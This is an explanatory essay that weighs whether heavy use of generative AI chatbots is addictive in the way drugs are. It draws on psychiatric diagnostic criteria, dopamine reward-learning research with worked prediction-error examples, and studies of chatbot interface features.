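# Is Heavy Use of Generative AI Addictive in the Way Drugs Are?

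## What the comparison with drugs claims

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, which reply to messages in fluent language. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of the research, the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026) cites a count of more than 987 million chatbot users worldwide and says the first scientific article on chatbot addiction appeared in 2024.

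Addiction is a lasting pattern of impaired control over a substance or activity that continues despite serious harm. Psychiatrists call addiction to an activity, such as gambling, a behavioural addiction. Researchers disagree about whether heavy chatbot use can become one. They also disagree about the popular claim that chatbots hook users through dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain, and keep them hooked much as a drug would.

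### Proponents and critics

Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction and wrote *Dopamine Nation*, made the comparison directly in a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 206 Anna Lembke Transcript* (2026). She used the word "drug" for behaviours as well as substances, and described AI as an "uber potent form of social media". She guessed that about 99 per cent of people are at least "pre addicted" to their digital devices. She also said that nobody needs more studies to know that digital media are addictive, because a look around the park is enough. That seems a weak basis for the claim, since a person absorbed in a phone could just as well be bored or answering a message from work.

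Two other proponents, Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon of the University of British Columbia, analysed 334 Reddit posts in which people described themselves as addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Shen calls their paper the first to make "a strong case for AI addiction", and Yoon complains that some researchers deny the problem is real.

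*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, a 2025 position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, uses the strongest language, warning of "digital heroin". The warning is a forecast about models that will soon create and personalise content within seconds, and the predicted harm depends on companies using such models to maximise engagement.

Some proponents are more careful about diagnosis than their comparisons suggest. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary in the trade journal Psychiatric Times, likens free chatbots to a drug pusher's free samples at the schoolyard, but says it is "far too early" to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals. The wording also varies with the audience. The journal abstract of *Big tech, the state, or you?* (Stahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports "preliminary evidence" for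 addictive properties, while an opinion piece on the same research, *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026), calls the evidence "strong".

Critics think "addiction" is the wrong word. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, reject it for intensive chatbot use because they find no robust evidence of impaired control, distress or damage to people's lives. Part of the dispute may be over labels. Clinicians have a similar argument about social media. In Scientific American's *Is social media addictive?*, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky regards addiction as the severe end of "problematic" use, while Bradley Zicherman, who treats young patients at Stanford, is content to use the term "social media addiction". Problematic use causes distress or disrupts life, but the term doesn't imply a diagnosis, and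 someone can accept that many people have the problem while doubting that many are addicted.

Calling a product addictive can carry legal weight. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman after concluding that Meta and Google had deliberately built Instagram and YouTube to be addictive, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her mental health problems and whether defective design directly caused her distress, but not whether the companies had created those problems. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

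### Four claims in one

The comparison with drugs bundles together at least four claims:

1. Using AI engages reward learning, the process by which people come to repeat what has paid off before.
2. Use escalates and escapes the user's control.
3. Stopping causes withdrawal, meaning symptoms that appear when a habitual drug or activity stops and that fade with time or on resuming it.
4. The mechanism and the severity resemble those of drugs.

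If people learn from the rewards of using a chatbot, their behaviour should follow those rewards. They might come back sooner after an unusually good reply, or feel an urge to open the app when they see its icon. Brain recordings made during chatbot use would also help test this. If people's use stayed the same however good or bad the replies were, that would count against the claim. Reward learning is probably the easiest of the four claims to establish, but also the least informative, because people also learn from reward when they eat, listen to music or talk to friends.

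Use that grows or holds steady while a person is trying to cut down would suggest loss of control. Rising use alone is not enough, since people use any tool more as it improves or as they find new uses for it. Sessions that regularly run longer than intended would also support the claim, as would continued use despite harm that the user recognises. It would count against the claim if use levelled off once the novelty wore off, or if people readily gave up the chatbot when it started to cause them problems.

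If heavy users go through withdrawal, their symptoms should appear or worsen after they stop, then ease over days or weeks, or vanish if they resume. Lembke told The Great Simplification that the first 10 to 14 days are the painful ones whatever the drug, and she expected roughly the same if the American internet went down, with irritability, low mood, anxiety and constant craving. Researchers can test this kind of prediction with a deactivation experiment, in which they choose users at random to give up a technology for a set time. If the people who stopped felt the same as those who carried on, or better, the withdrawal claim would lose much of its support. Distress alone would not confirm the claim, because a person may be annoyed at losing a useful tool or grieve for a lost companion, and either reaction could be hard to tell from withdrawal.

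To show that heavy chatbot use is addictive in the way drugs are, proponents would need to find lasting changes of the kind that drugs cause, and harm on roughly the same scale. It is not enough that chatbots and cocaine both affect the brain's reward system, because ordinary pleasures do too. In The Great Simplification, Lembke says that 10 to 15 per cent of Americans have an alcohol use disorder at some point in their lives, and about 10 per cent have a drug use disorder. She adds that no good numbers exist for behavioural addictions. The Psychiatric Times commentary accepts that drugs kill many more people every year than chatbots ever will.

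These claims can be true or false separately. Coffee drinkers who stop often get withdrawal headaches, yet few of them have lost control of their lives to coffee. Patients who take opioids for pain as prescribed can become physically dependent, meaning that their bodies adapt to the drug so that stopping causes withdrawal, without being addicted. Gamblers can lose control without taking a drug. Evidence for one of the claims about AI therefore supports the others less than the popular version implies.

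### What the diagnostic manuals require

Psychiatrists mostly work from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (currently DSM-5-TR) and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (currently ICD-11, the eleventh revision).

For drugs, DSM-5-TR sets out eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, in four groups:

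- Impaired control: taking more of the substance or taking it for longer than intended, wanting or failing to cut down, spending a great deal of time on it, and craving it.
- Social impairment: failing in duties at work, school or home, continuing despite trouble with other people, and giving up important activities.
- Risky use: using the substance where that is physically dangerous, and continuing despite knowing that it causes or worsens a physical or psychological problem.
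- Pharmacological signs: tolerance, which means needing more to get the same effect, and withdrawal.

The manual requires at least two criteria within twelve months for a mild disorder, four for a moderate one and six for a severe one. In the Great Simplification interview, Lembke treats two as the threshold for addiction, but the manual does not use "addiction" as a diagnostic term, and many clinicians reserve the word for severe cases. The manual also requires that the pattern of use lead to clinically significant impairment or distress. Without that requirement, anyone who often chats with a bot for longer than planned and has tried to cut down would qualify for a mild disorder. Lembke also emphasizes harm, and calls continued use despite consequences the hallmark of addiction.

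Gambling disorder is the precedent for an addiction without a drug. Earlier editions of the American psychiatric manual, the DSM, classed it as an impulse disorder, according to *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders*, and in 2013 DSM-5 moved it to the same chapter as alcohol and drugs. A diagnosis requires four of nine criteria. According to *Addiction spectrum disorder*, a review of concepts of addiction, these include raising the stakes to keep up the excitement, irritability on trying to stop, gambling to cope with stress, and "chasing" losses with further bets. DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further research, with a tentative threshold of five of nine criteria within a year, according to *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, a study of German adolescents.

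ICD-11 lists gaming disorder as a full diagnosis, and its criteria are simpler. The person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates it despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause significant distress or impairment and normally last at least twelve months. Neither tolerance nor withdrawal is required, so even if chatbot use caused no withdrawal, a disorder modelled on gaming disorder could still exist, although it would be less like drug addiction.

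No diagnostic manual lists an AI disorder. Vasiliu considers the current evidence insufficient for a diagnosis and for now proposes looking for loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance and continued use despite known harm. The absence of an official diagnosis doesn't prove much, since gambling entered the American manual in 1980 but wasn't grouped with drug disorders until more than thirty years later. ICD-11 does have a residual category for "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours", and Matthias Brand and colleagues have proposed three tests for including a behaviour in it. *Does nose spray addiction exist?*, a study of people who overuse decongestant sprays, sets out these tests. Researchers must show that the behaviour causes clinically relevant harm in daily life, that existing theories of addiction explain it, and that it involves the psychological and,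 where possible, neurobiological mechanisms known from other addictions.

### A broad definition and a strict one

Outside the manuals, many researchers use the components model of the British psychologist Mark Griffiths. It defines a behaviour as addictive if the behaviour has six features, which *Addiction spectrum disorder* lists as overlaps with substance use disorders. Salience means the activity dominates the person's thoughts, and mood modification means it reliably changes how the person feels. Tolerance and withdrawal are taken from drug addiction. Conflict covers clashes with other people, obligations or the person's own wishes, and relapse means returning to the old pattern after trying to stop. Shen and Yoon used six components of this kind to analyse their Reddit posts.

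The model is easy to apply and covers a wide range of behaviour. *Does nose spray addiction exist?* found that the decongestant spray users it studied fitted the model. Some of the components also describe ordinary enthusiasm. An amateur violinist may think about music all day, play to lift a bad mood, practise for longer each year and become restless on a trip without the instrument. Griffiths's answer is that healthy enthusiasms add to a person's life while addictions take away from it. This is sensible, but it makes the distinction depend mostly on the conflict component.

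Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in the journal *Addiction* in 2017, with the aim of not turning common behaviours into illnesses. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, a Hungarian study of people prone to excessive daydreaming, restates its terms. The behaviour must be clearly separate from normal conduct, including passionate engagement. It must cause serious functional impairment or distress, and it must persist. The definition then excludes four kinds of case:

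- An underlying disorder, such as depression, explains the behaviour.
- The impairment follows from a willful choice, as when an athlete trains through injuries.
- Intense involvement takes time and attention from the rest of life without causing impairment or distress.
- The behaviour is a way of coping, whether helpful or harmful.

Some evidence supports requiring a problem to persist before calling it an addiction. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review of systematic reviews, cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary. A student's worst month would therefore be a poor guide to whether the student has a lasting problem.

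The coping exclusion is much more debatable. Gambling to relieve stress counts towards gambling disorder in the DSM, and mood modification is one of Griffiths's components of addiction. If a user says that the chatbot makes a bad evening bearable, that is a sign of addiction under these two definitions but a reason to rule it out under the strict one. Many people drink to cope, and clinicians do not conclude that they cannot be alcoholics. Still, the exclusion guards against a real mistake. If someone retreats into a chatbot because of untreated depression, taking the chatbot away may leave the depression unchanged, and Vasiliu thinks that problematic use may be secondary coping of this sort in many cases. The requirements of impairment and persistence seem right, but coping seems more like a reason to investigate further than a reason to rule out addiction.

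### Three kinds of dependence

Researchers also use the word "dependence" for quite different conditions, adding to the confusion. Vasiliu uses it for frequent use and a felt need for the chatbot, which need not involve a loss of control, and places it between problematic use and addiction on a scale. In *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* it means voluntarily handing one's own thinking over to the machine. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of how researchers have framed problematic AI use, has the distinction in its title. A single scale is misleading here, since somebody who delegates more and more work to AI need not be on the way to craving it. Separating three conditions is clearer, and an invented case may help explain each.

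Use is compulsive when a person keeps repeating it despite wanting or trying to cut down. For example, a student might spend two hours a night in romantic role-play with a companion chatbot (one built or used for friendship, romance or role-play). She often can't stop at 3 a.m., even though she has lectures in the morning. She has deleted the app several times but always reinstalls it, and she is failing a course because she doesn't sleep enough.

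Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort, company or control of one's mood. For example, a widower might talk to a chatbot for an hour every evening about his day and his late wife. He would be upset to lose it, but he sleeps well, sees his daughter on Sundays and has no wish to stop.

Task reliance means leaving work or thinking to AI so much that one does it less well, or not at all, without AI. For example, a programmer might write code with an AI tool for ten hours a day, stop in the evening, and not think about the tool on holiday, but have become slow at debugging by hand when the service goes down.

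The student comes closest to addiction. If the DSM's drug criteria are applied to chatbots, she meets at least three: she chats for longer than she intends, fails to cut down and neglects her studies. She also fits the ICD-11 pattern for gaming if it has lasted long enough. On Griffiths's model the answer is less certain, because salience, conflict and relapse seem clear but nobody has yet asked about tolerance or withdrawal. Under the strict definition, the answer depends on why she does it. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues would not call the role-play an addiction if it is an escape from depression or loneliness, however much it harms her studies.

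The widower does not qualify under any of these definitions. His chats alter his mood and he may look forward to them all day, but he has not lost control and nothing in his life has suffered. The strict definition would exclude him both because he is not impaired and because he is coping with a bereavement. If he began to turn down his daughter's visits to chat, and found he could not stop when he wanted to, he would have moved from emotional dependence into compulsive use, and the case for a diagnosis would be much stronger. Distress at the chatbot's disappearance would not be enough for a diagnosis, since people also grieve for things they were never addicted to.

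The programmer meets at most one DSM criterion, spending a great deal of time on the activity, and he lacks the impairment or distress that the manual requires before any criteria are counted. His difficulty without the tool may look like withdrawal, but withdrawal fades with time, whereas he would need practice to regain a lost skill. The harm he risks is deskilling, which *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) names alongside addiction as a neglected danger of AI. Deskilling may affect more people than addiction does, but it would call for a different remedy, such as regular practice without the tool, and evidence for it would not be evidence that AI works like a drug.

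The programmer spends by far the most time with AI, five times as many hours as the student. But *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, a 2026 paper on behavioural addictions, reports that researchers in the field warn that frequency or amount of use is not enough to establish an addiction. In a case that Vasiliu retells, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT. His sleep and work both suffered, though many office workers now spend far more time with the same program.

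## What dopamine does and how drugs change it

Robinson and Berridge (2024) write in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they, like other neuroscientists, once thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical, but experiments on rats changed their minds. People who say that chatbots hook their users through dopamine often hold a similar view, in which each good reply delivers a small dose of enjoyment.

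The researchers judged whether rats enjoyed a taste by watching their faces, which meant the rats didn't have to work for anything. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. The team used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions deep in the brain that help to govern motivation and movement. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike the taste.

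Studies of people have found similar results. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes and chocolate. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards, but not how much they like them. Researchers can use a rat's expression to measure only the pleasure of taste, but together with the human ratings, this evidence makes it hard to defend the idea that dopamine is a pleasure chemical.

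### The reward prediction error

The best-supported account of what dopamine does concerns learning. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys as they received fruit juice. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected these recordings with a theory of learning from computer science.

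The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how an unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire faster. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the signal appeared but the juice did not, firing dropped below its usual rate. So the firing tracked the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, rather than the juice itself.

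The theory, temporal-difference learning, defines the error at each moment as:

error = reward + γ × (value of the next state) − (value of the present state)

A state is a situation, such as "the light is on". Its value is the total future reward that the animal has learned to expect from there. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the animal corrects the value of the state it has just left:

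new value = old value + learning rate × error

Suppose a light always comes before a reward of 1, nothing else happens afterwards, and the learning rate is 0.5. The value of the next state is then 0. At first the animal expects nothing from the light, so the light's value is also 0. The first reward produces an error of 1, which raises the light's value to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875. The error halves each time, so learning nearly stops as the light comes to predict the reward correctly.

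If the reward then does not arrive, the error is 0 − 0.875, and the light's value falls by half. The formula also explains why the burst of firing moves to the light. When the light comes on without warning, the reward the animal expects rises from 0 to nearly 1, and that rise is itself a positive error. If a tone always came before the light, the burst would eventually move to the tone.

People can still enjoy a reward when the prediction error is zero. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) gives the example of a drinks machine. If someone pays the right amount and gets the drink they expected, they have nothing new to learn about the machine but still enjoy the drink.

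Monkeys' dopamine neurons might fire in step with the error without causing any learning. In 2013, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons cause learning, using a procedure called blocking. They taught rats that a sound predicted sugar, then added a visual cue to the sound. Rats normally learn little about the visual cue, because the sound already predicts the sugar and leaves no error to learn from. But when the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the visual cue and later went to look for sugar when that cue appeared alone. Activating the neurons at other times had no such effect.

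Not every dopamine neuron fits the theory neatly. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, researchers recorded 44 neurons in healthy rats. Thirteen changed their firing significantly when a reward was unexpected, and seven did when an expected reward failed to come. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, note that some dopamine neurons respond to painful or merely striking events. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, thinks such responses are limited when experimenters use proper controls. Either way, many dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, and the Steinberg experiment is good evidence that this signal causes learning.

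### A surge that learning cannot cancel

With natural rewards, then, the dopamine signal teaches the brain to predict the reward, which removes the prediction error that caused the signal. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) modeled what would happen if a drug raised dopamine chemically, however well the user had learned to predict the drug's reward. The model treats a drug as an ordinary reward plus a surge of dopamine that learning cannot cancel. The prediction error is then either the ordinary error plus the surge or the surge alone, whichever is larger.

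If we add a surge of 0.5 to the earlier example, the first dose produces an error of 1.5 and raises the value of the light from 0 to 0.75. The second produces an error of 0.75 and raises the value to 1.125. The animal now expects more than the drug's ordinary reward of 1, so without the surge the error would be negative and the value would fall. But in Redish's model the error can't drop below 0.5, so the third dose raises the value to 1.375, and every later dose adds another 0.25, without limit.

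| Reward number | Error, ordinary reward | Value afterwards | Error, drug | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.5 | 1.625 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 3.125 |

The runaway growth depends on that floor. If the surge only added 0.5 to the ordinary error, the value would level off at 1.5, and the drug would behave like a somewhat bigger reward. Redish called limitless growth "highly unlikely" in a real brain. In another version of his model, each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1 per cent, and the values stayed finite while the results looked otherwise similar. His simulations also used a much smaller surge (0.025, compared with a reward of 1), so the preference for the drug built up over hundreds of choices.

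The model accounts for some familiar features of addiction. Simulated users became less sensitive to price with experience, and a price rise reduced their choices of the drug about half as much as their choices of a natural reward. They still gave up the drug if the alternative was good enough, which fits the partial success of treatments that give people vouchers for staying off cocaine.

Redish's predictions have a mixed record. He expected experienced animals to release dopamine twice, once at the cue and again at the drug. Researchers found both surges in rats taking cocaine, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. He also predicted that drugs would not show blocking, because the surge should keep teaching the animal about a second cue even when the first already predicts the drug. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007, and their rats did show blocking.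 In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, however small, but the rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction.

The best evidence in the model's favour comes from research on nicotine. In *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders*, Jaffe and colleagues trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine, using one cue for ten daily sessions and then adding a second cue for four more. Rats in the food group worked significantly less for the second cue if the first had already predicted the food, as blocking implies. The nicotine group showed no significant difference. Redish (2021) adds that most of the nicotine rats did show normal blocking, and that only the strong responders to nicotine lacked it.

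Redish suggests that the earlier tests failed because only a minority of animals ever come to overvalue a drug. This fits other findings that rats reliably choose water sweetened with saccharin over cocaine, except for a subset that prefer cocaine and will also cross an electrified floor to get it. Older experiments had made cocaine look more valuable than sweet water because rats would press a lever many more times for it. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* attributes much of that difference to cocaine's stimulant effect, which builds up over successive doses and makes rats press more. With a ten-minute pause after each reward, rats worked about as hard for sweet water as for cocaine. Redish's explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after the predictions had failed. A more convincing test would identify the vulnerable animals first and then check whether only they lack blocking.

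Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues (2019) studied dopamine without using a drug. In *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, rats held down a lever to have their dopamine neurons stimulated directly with light. In theory, learning to expect the stimulation should not shrink the dopamine burst it causes, so the lever's value should keep rising until the rat works as hard as it can, even for weak stimulation. Instead, rats offered medium stimulation worked at a steady, medium rate. The researchers had stable results from nine rats working for light and 26 working for electrical stimulation, but measured dopamine and behaviour together in only two. *Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?* (2024), from the same laboratory, also reports stable work rates below the maximum. The brain may offset the repeated bursts, or dopamine may change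 behaviour less directly than the theory assumes.

*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises the model by adding a threshold for reward that rises with long drug use, which allows for blocking with cocaine. Drugs may also impair learning from bad outcomes. In *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states*, animals on cocaine or amphetamine learned from wins as well as they had before but much less from losses, perhaps because the excess dopamine masked the dip in dopamine that normally follows a disappointment.

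Gambling is a problem for the 2004 model because it involves no drug to cause a chemical surge. The review *Disordered gambling* notes that the model seems to make drugs uniquely capable of causing addiction, and describes the human tests of it as equivocal. Redish now regards the surge as one of many faults in decision-making that can lead to addiction. Gamblers, for instance, may learn from their wins while explaining away their losses. Chatbots, like gambling, involve no drug. A reply reaches the dopamine neurons through the senses, and the user can learn what to expect from it. Replies of uneven quality might keep producing prediction errors, as slot machines do, but that mechanism differs from a drug-induced surge that learning cannot cancel.

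### When wanting grows and liking doesn't

Robinson and Berridge explain addiction more through motivation than through learning. Their incentive-sensitisation theory, first published in 1993, starts from the finding that repeated drug use weakens some of a drug's effects and strengthens others. Researchers call the strengthening sensitisation. In vulnerable people, repeated, spaced doses make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The change can last for months or years after the last dose.

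Robinson and Berridge argue that dopamine drives wanting, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, rather than pleasure. On their account, sensitisation makes users want the drug more, while they like it the same amount or less. If dopamine produced pleasure, sensitised users should enjoy the drug more and perhaps need less of it, and no one thinks addiction works like that. Sensitised wanting would also explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over and why craving comes in bursts. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, and much more as the plane nears its destination.

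Wanting in this sense can be unconscious. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press a button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They called both buttons worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. *The dark side of emotion* describes a related effect in rats. When given stimulants, they compulsively pressed a lever just for a signal that had earlier accompanied water.

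Much of the evidence for sensitisation comes from rodents, and researchers have argued about whether it occurs in primates. Robinson and Berridge cite a review that found compelling evidence in both monkeys and humans, though they are defending their own theory. They do not claim that the theory applies to everyone who takes drugs. By their figures, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop by their thirties or forties without help.

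The theory does not obviously exclude behavioural addictions. Some Parkinson's patients develop an addiction-like syndrome on medication that boosts dopamine, and a few begin to gamble compulsively, so people can evidently develop an intense wanting for an activity. But a drug has altered these patients' dopamine systems, so their cases can't show that an activity could do so by itself. For chatbots, the theory would predict that heavy users feel a growing urge to open the app but enjoy it the same amount or less. A user who wants the chatbot more because it has become more useful or more fun would not fit the pattern.

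### Drug action, tolerance and withdrawal

Drugs raise dopamine in several ways. Neurons normally take dopamine back up after releasing it. Cocaine blocks this reuptake, so dopamine builds up outside the cells. Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine. Opioids such as heroin and morphine act indirectly, by activating mu-opioid receptors and so reducing the activity of neighbouring cells that usually inhibit dopamine neurons. Nicotine excites dopamine neurons through receptors for acetylcholine, another signalling chemical, while alcohol acts on many targets. Keiflin and Janak list all of these, along with cannabinoids, among the drugs that increase dopamine in animals to varying degrees.

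The body adapts to drugs. When a drug overstimulates a type of receptor, cells may withdraw some of those receptors from their surface, which produces tolerance. Physical dependence often accompanies tolerance because the adaptations outlast the drug. A person who suddenly stops taking opioids may have aches, sweating and diarrhoea for days, and a heavy drinker who stops may have tremors or even fatal seizures.

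For much of the twentieth century, researchers thought people stayed addicted to avoid withdrawal. In 1974, Solomon and Corbit proposed opponent-process theory, in which each pleasant drug effect sets off an unpleasant reaction that restores balance. With repetition, the reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, so the user enjoys the drug less and feels worse when it wears off. Lembke uses similar reasoning to predict that the first days without the internet will be painful.

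Withdrawal is a poor guide to addiction, though. Cocaine is highly addictive, yet one study that Robinson and Berridge cite found even heavy users had fairly mild symptoms after stopping, with no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days. People also relapse after detoxification, when withdrawal can no longer be the reason. Chatbots do not bind to receptors, so if their heavy users feel bad after stopping, the cause is not adaptation to a drug.

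### Dopamine rises from food, sex and drugs

Popular accounts often rank pleasures and drugs by how much dopamine they release. The figures usually come from microdialysis in rats, in which a thin probe in the brain collects fluid for several minutes at a time. Teaching slides from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse show dopamine in the nucleus accumbens peaking at roughly 150 per cent of its resting level for food and 200 per cent for sex. The slides show peaks of between 200 and 250 per cent for morphine, alcohol and nicotine, about 350 per cent for cocaine, and 1,000 per cent or more for amphetamine.

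These numbers are less informative than they look. The experimenters chose the doses, and a different dose would give a different figure. Samples that take minutes to collect also average over the brief bursts of dopamine that learning depends on. The ranking does not match what is known about addiction either. Nicotine raises dopamine only a little more than sex does, yet *The neuroscience of drug reward and addiction* (Volkow, 2019) attributes about 480,000 deaths a year to tobacco. Smoke causes most of these deaths, but people keep smoking because of the nicotine.

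The timing of the dopamine may matter more than the amount. Keiflin and Janak compare experiments that used a faster method, which can detect changes within a fraction of a second. Food produces a brief burst of dopamine when it arrives, and the burst fades as the animal learns to expect the food. After a short delay, an injection of cocaine produces a long-lasting increase in the number and size of bursts, and it still does so when the animal fully expects the drug.

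Cocaine also changes the brain for longer than food does. When rats work for cocaine, the connections that excite their dopamine neurons become stronger and stay that way for at least three months. Working for food strengthens the same connections for only about a week. Keiflin and Janak interpret the short-lived change as normal learning and the long-lived one as an exaggerated form of it. To compare chatbots with food and cocaine, researchers would need to know whether the dopamine response fades once users know what to expect, and how long any change in the brain lasts. They could not learn either of these by measuring the dopamine peak during a good conversation.

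### Is addiction a brain disease?

Nora Volkow, who directed the National Institute on Drug Abuse for many years, and the neuroscientist George Koob are leading advocates of the view that addiction is a brain disease. On their account, repeated drug use weakens dopamine signalling, makes the brain's stress systems more active, and impairs the prefrontal cortex, which helps people restrain their impulses. Users therefore find the drug and other activities less rewarding, feel worse without the drug, and are less able to resist it. Proponents cite brain scans in which people with addictions had fewer available D2 dopamine receptors.

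Robinson and Berridge accept that drugs change the brain but dispute this description of the change. Low D2 levels might result from years of heavy drug use rather than cause addiction, and some studies have not found them. Even people with low levels often react strongly to drug cues, which suggests too much wanting rather than a general shortage of dopamine. Scans in a bare laboratory may also miss the sensitised dopamine response that cocaine users show when they prepare the drug with their usual equipment. Popular advice about "resetting" one's dopamine assumes that the system is depleted. If Robinson and Berridge are right, a few weeks of abstinence could end any withdrawal but leave cues as tempting as before.

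Other critics object to the word "disease". Most drug users cut down when prices rise, and people choosing between cocaine and money take less cocaine as the sum increases. Redish concludes that addiction is better seen as a symptom with many possible causes, so two people with the same habit may need different treatment. These points seem right, but they do not refute the disease view. Someone with badly impaired self-control may still respond to a large enough incentive, and many diseases have several causes. The critics' evidence does count against the stronger claim that a drug takes over the brain and leaves the user no choice.

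Dopamine may also not explain addiction to every drug. In 2015 David Nutt and colleagues reviewed forty years of research and concluded that dopamine was central to stimulant addiction but much less important, if it mattered at all, in addiction to opioids and cannabis. Some of the animal evidence comes from a 1982 experiment in which Aaron Ettenberg, Koob and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The drug changed how much cocaine the rats took, but the same doses did not change how much heroin they took. More recent experiments in mice suggest that dopamine neurons do contribute to heroin's appeal, so the question is not settled. But if Nutt and colleagues are even partly right, people can have a severe drug addiction in which dopamine plays only a small part.

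Dopamine release does not show that someone is addicted. Schultz's monkeys released dopamine when they saw a light that signaled juice, and all learning from reward seems to involve it. If a scanner detected dopamine release while someone read a chatbot's reply, the most likely explanation would be that the reply was better than expected.

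## Chatbot features that could work as rewards

A chatbot cannot raise dopamine chemically, so anyone who calls it addictive by design has to point to how it delivers rewards. Shen and Yoon did this in a 2025 conference paper on "dark addiction patterns", which preceded their study of Reddit posts. They compared the interfaces of eight chatbots (Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika) with earlier research on addiction. *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) lists the four features they identified: unpredictable answers, the gradual display of text, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable replies.

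Shen and Yoon inferred the effects of these features from research on slot machines, social media and the brain. They did not measure dopamine or test whether the features made people use a chatbot more. The inference is much stronger for some features than for others.

### Unpredictable answers

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, and users can't be sure they will like the next answer. Shen and Yoon compare this to playing a slot machine, because uncertainty about a reward tends to increase dopamine release.

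Slot machines pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, in which a reward comes after a number of responses that varies unpredictably around an average. In the 1950s, Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner showed that pigeons on such schedules peck quickly, rarely pause, and keep going long after the food stops. Their persistence makes sense because a failure is weaker evidence of a change when rewards are unpredictable. If a machine has always paid out, one failure suggests that something has changed. But if it pays out at random on one press in ten, any ten presses have about a 35 per cent chance of all failing.

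The dopamine finding comes from a 2003 study in which Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz showed monkeys pictures that predicted juice with different probabilities. While the monkeys waited, the firing of some dopamine neurons rose gradually, and the rise was largest when the chance of juice was one half. This looks like a response to uncertainty itself, but Yael Niv and colleagues proposed a more ordinary explanation in 2005. These neurons can raise their firing rate much further than they can lower it, so ordinary prediction errors, averaged over many trials, could produce the same gradual rise.

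Neither finding means that uncertainty makes an activity more and more valuable. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives half the time, so the user comes to expect 0.5. A win produces a reward prediction error of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and a miss produces 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. These errors persist, whereas those from a guaranteed reward would fade, but they average zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, a win raises the value from 0.5 to 0.55 and a miss lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45, so it stays around 0.5. Even unbroken wins could not raise it above 1. In Redish's original model of drugs, by contrast, every dose adds to the value.

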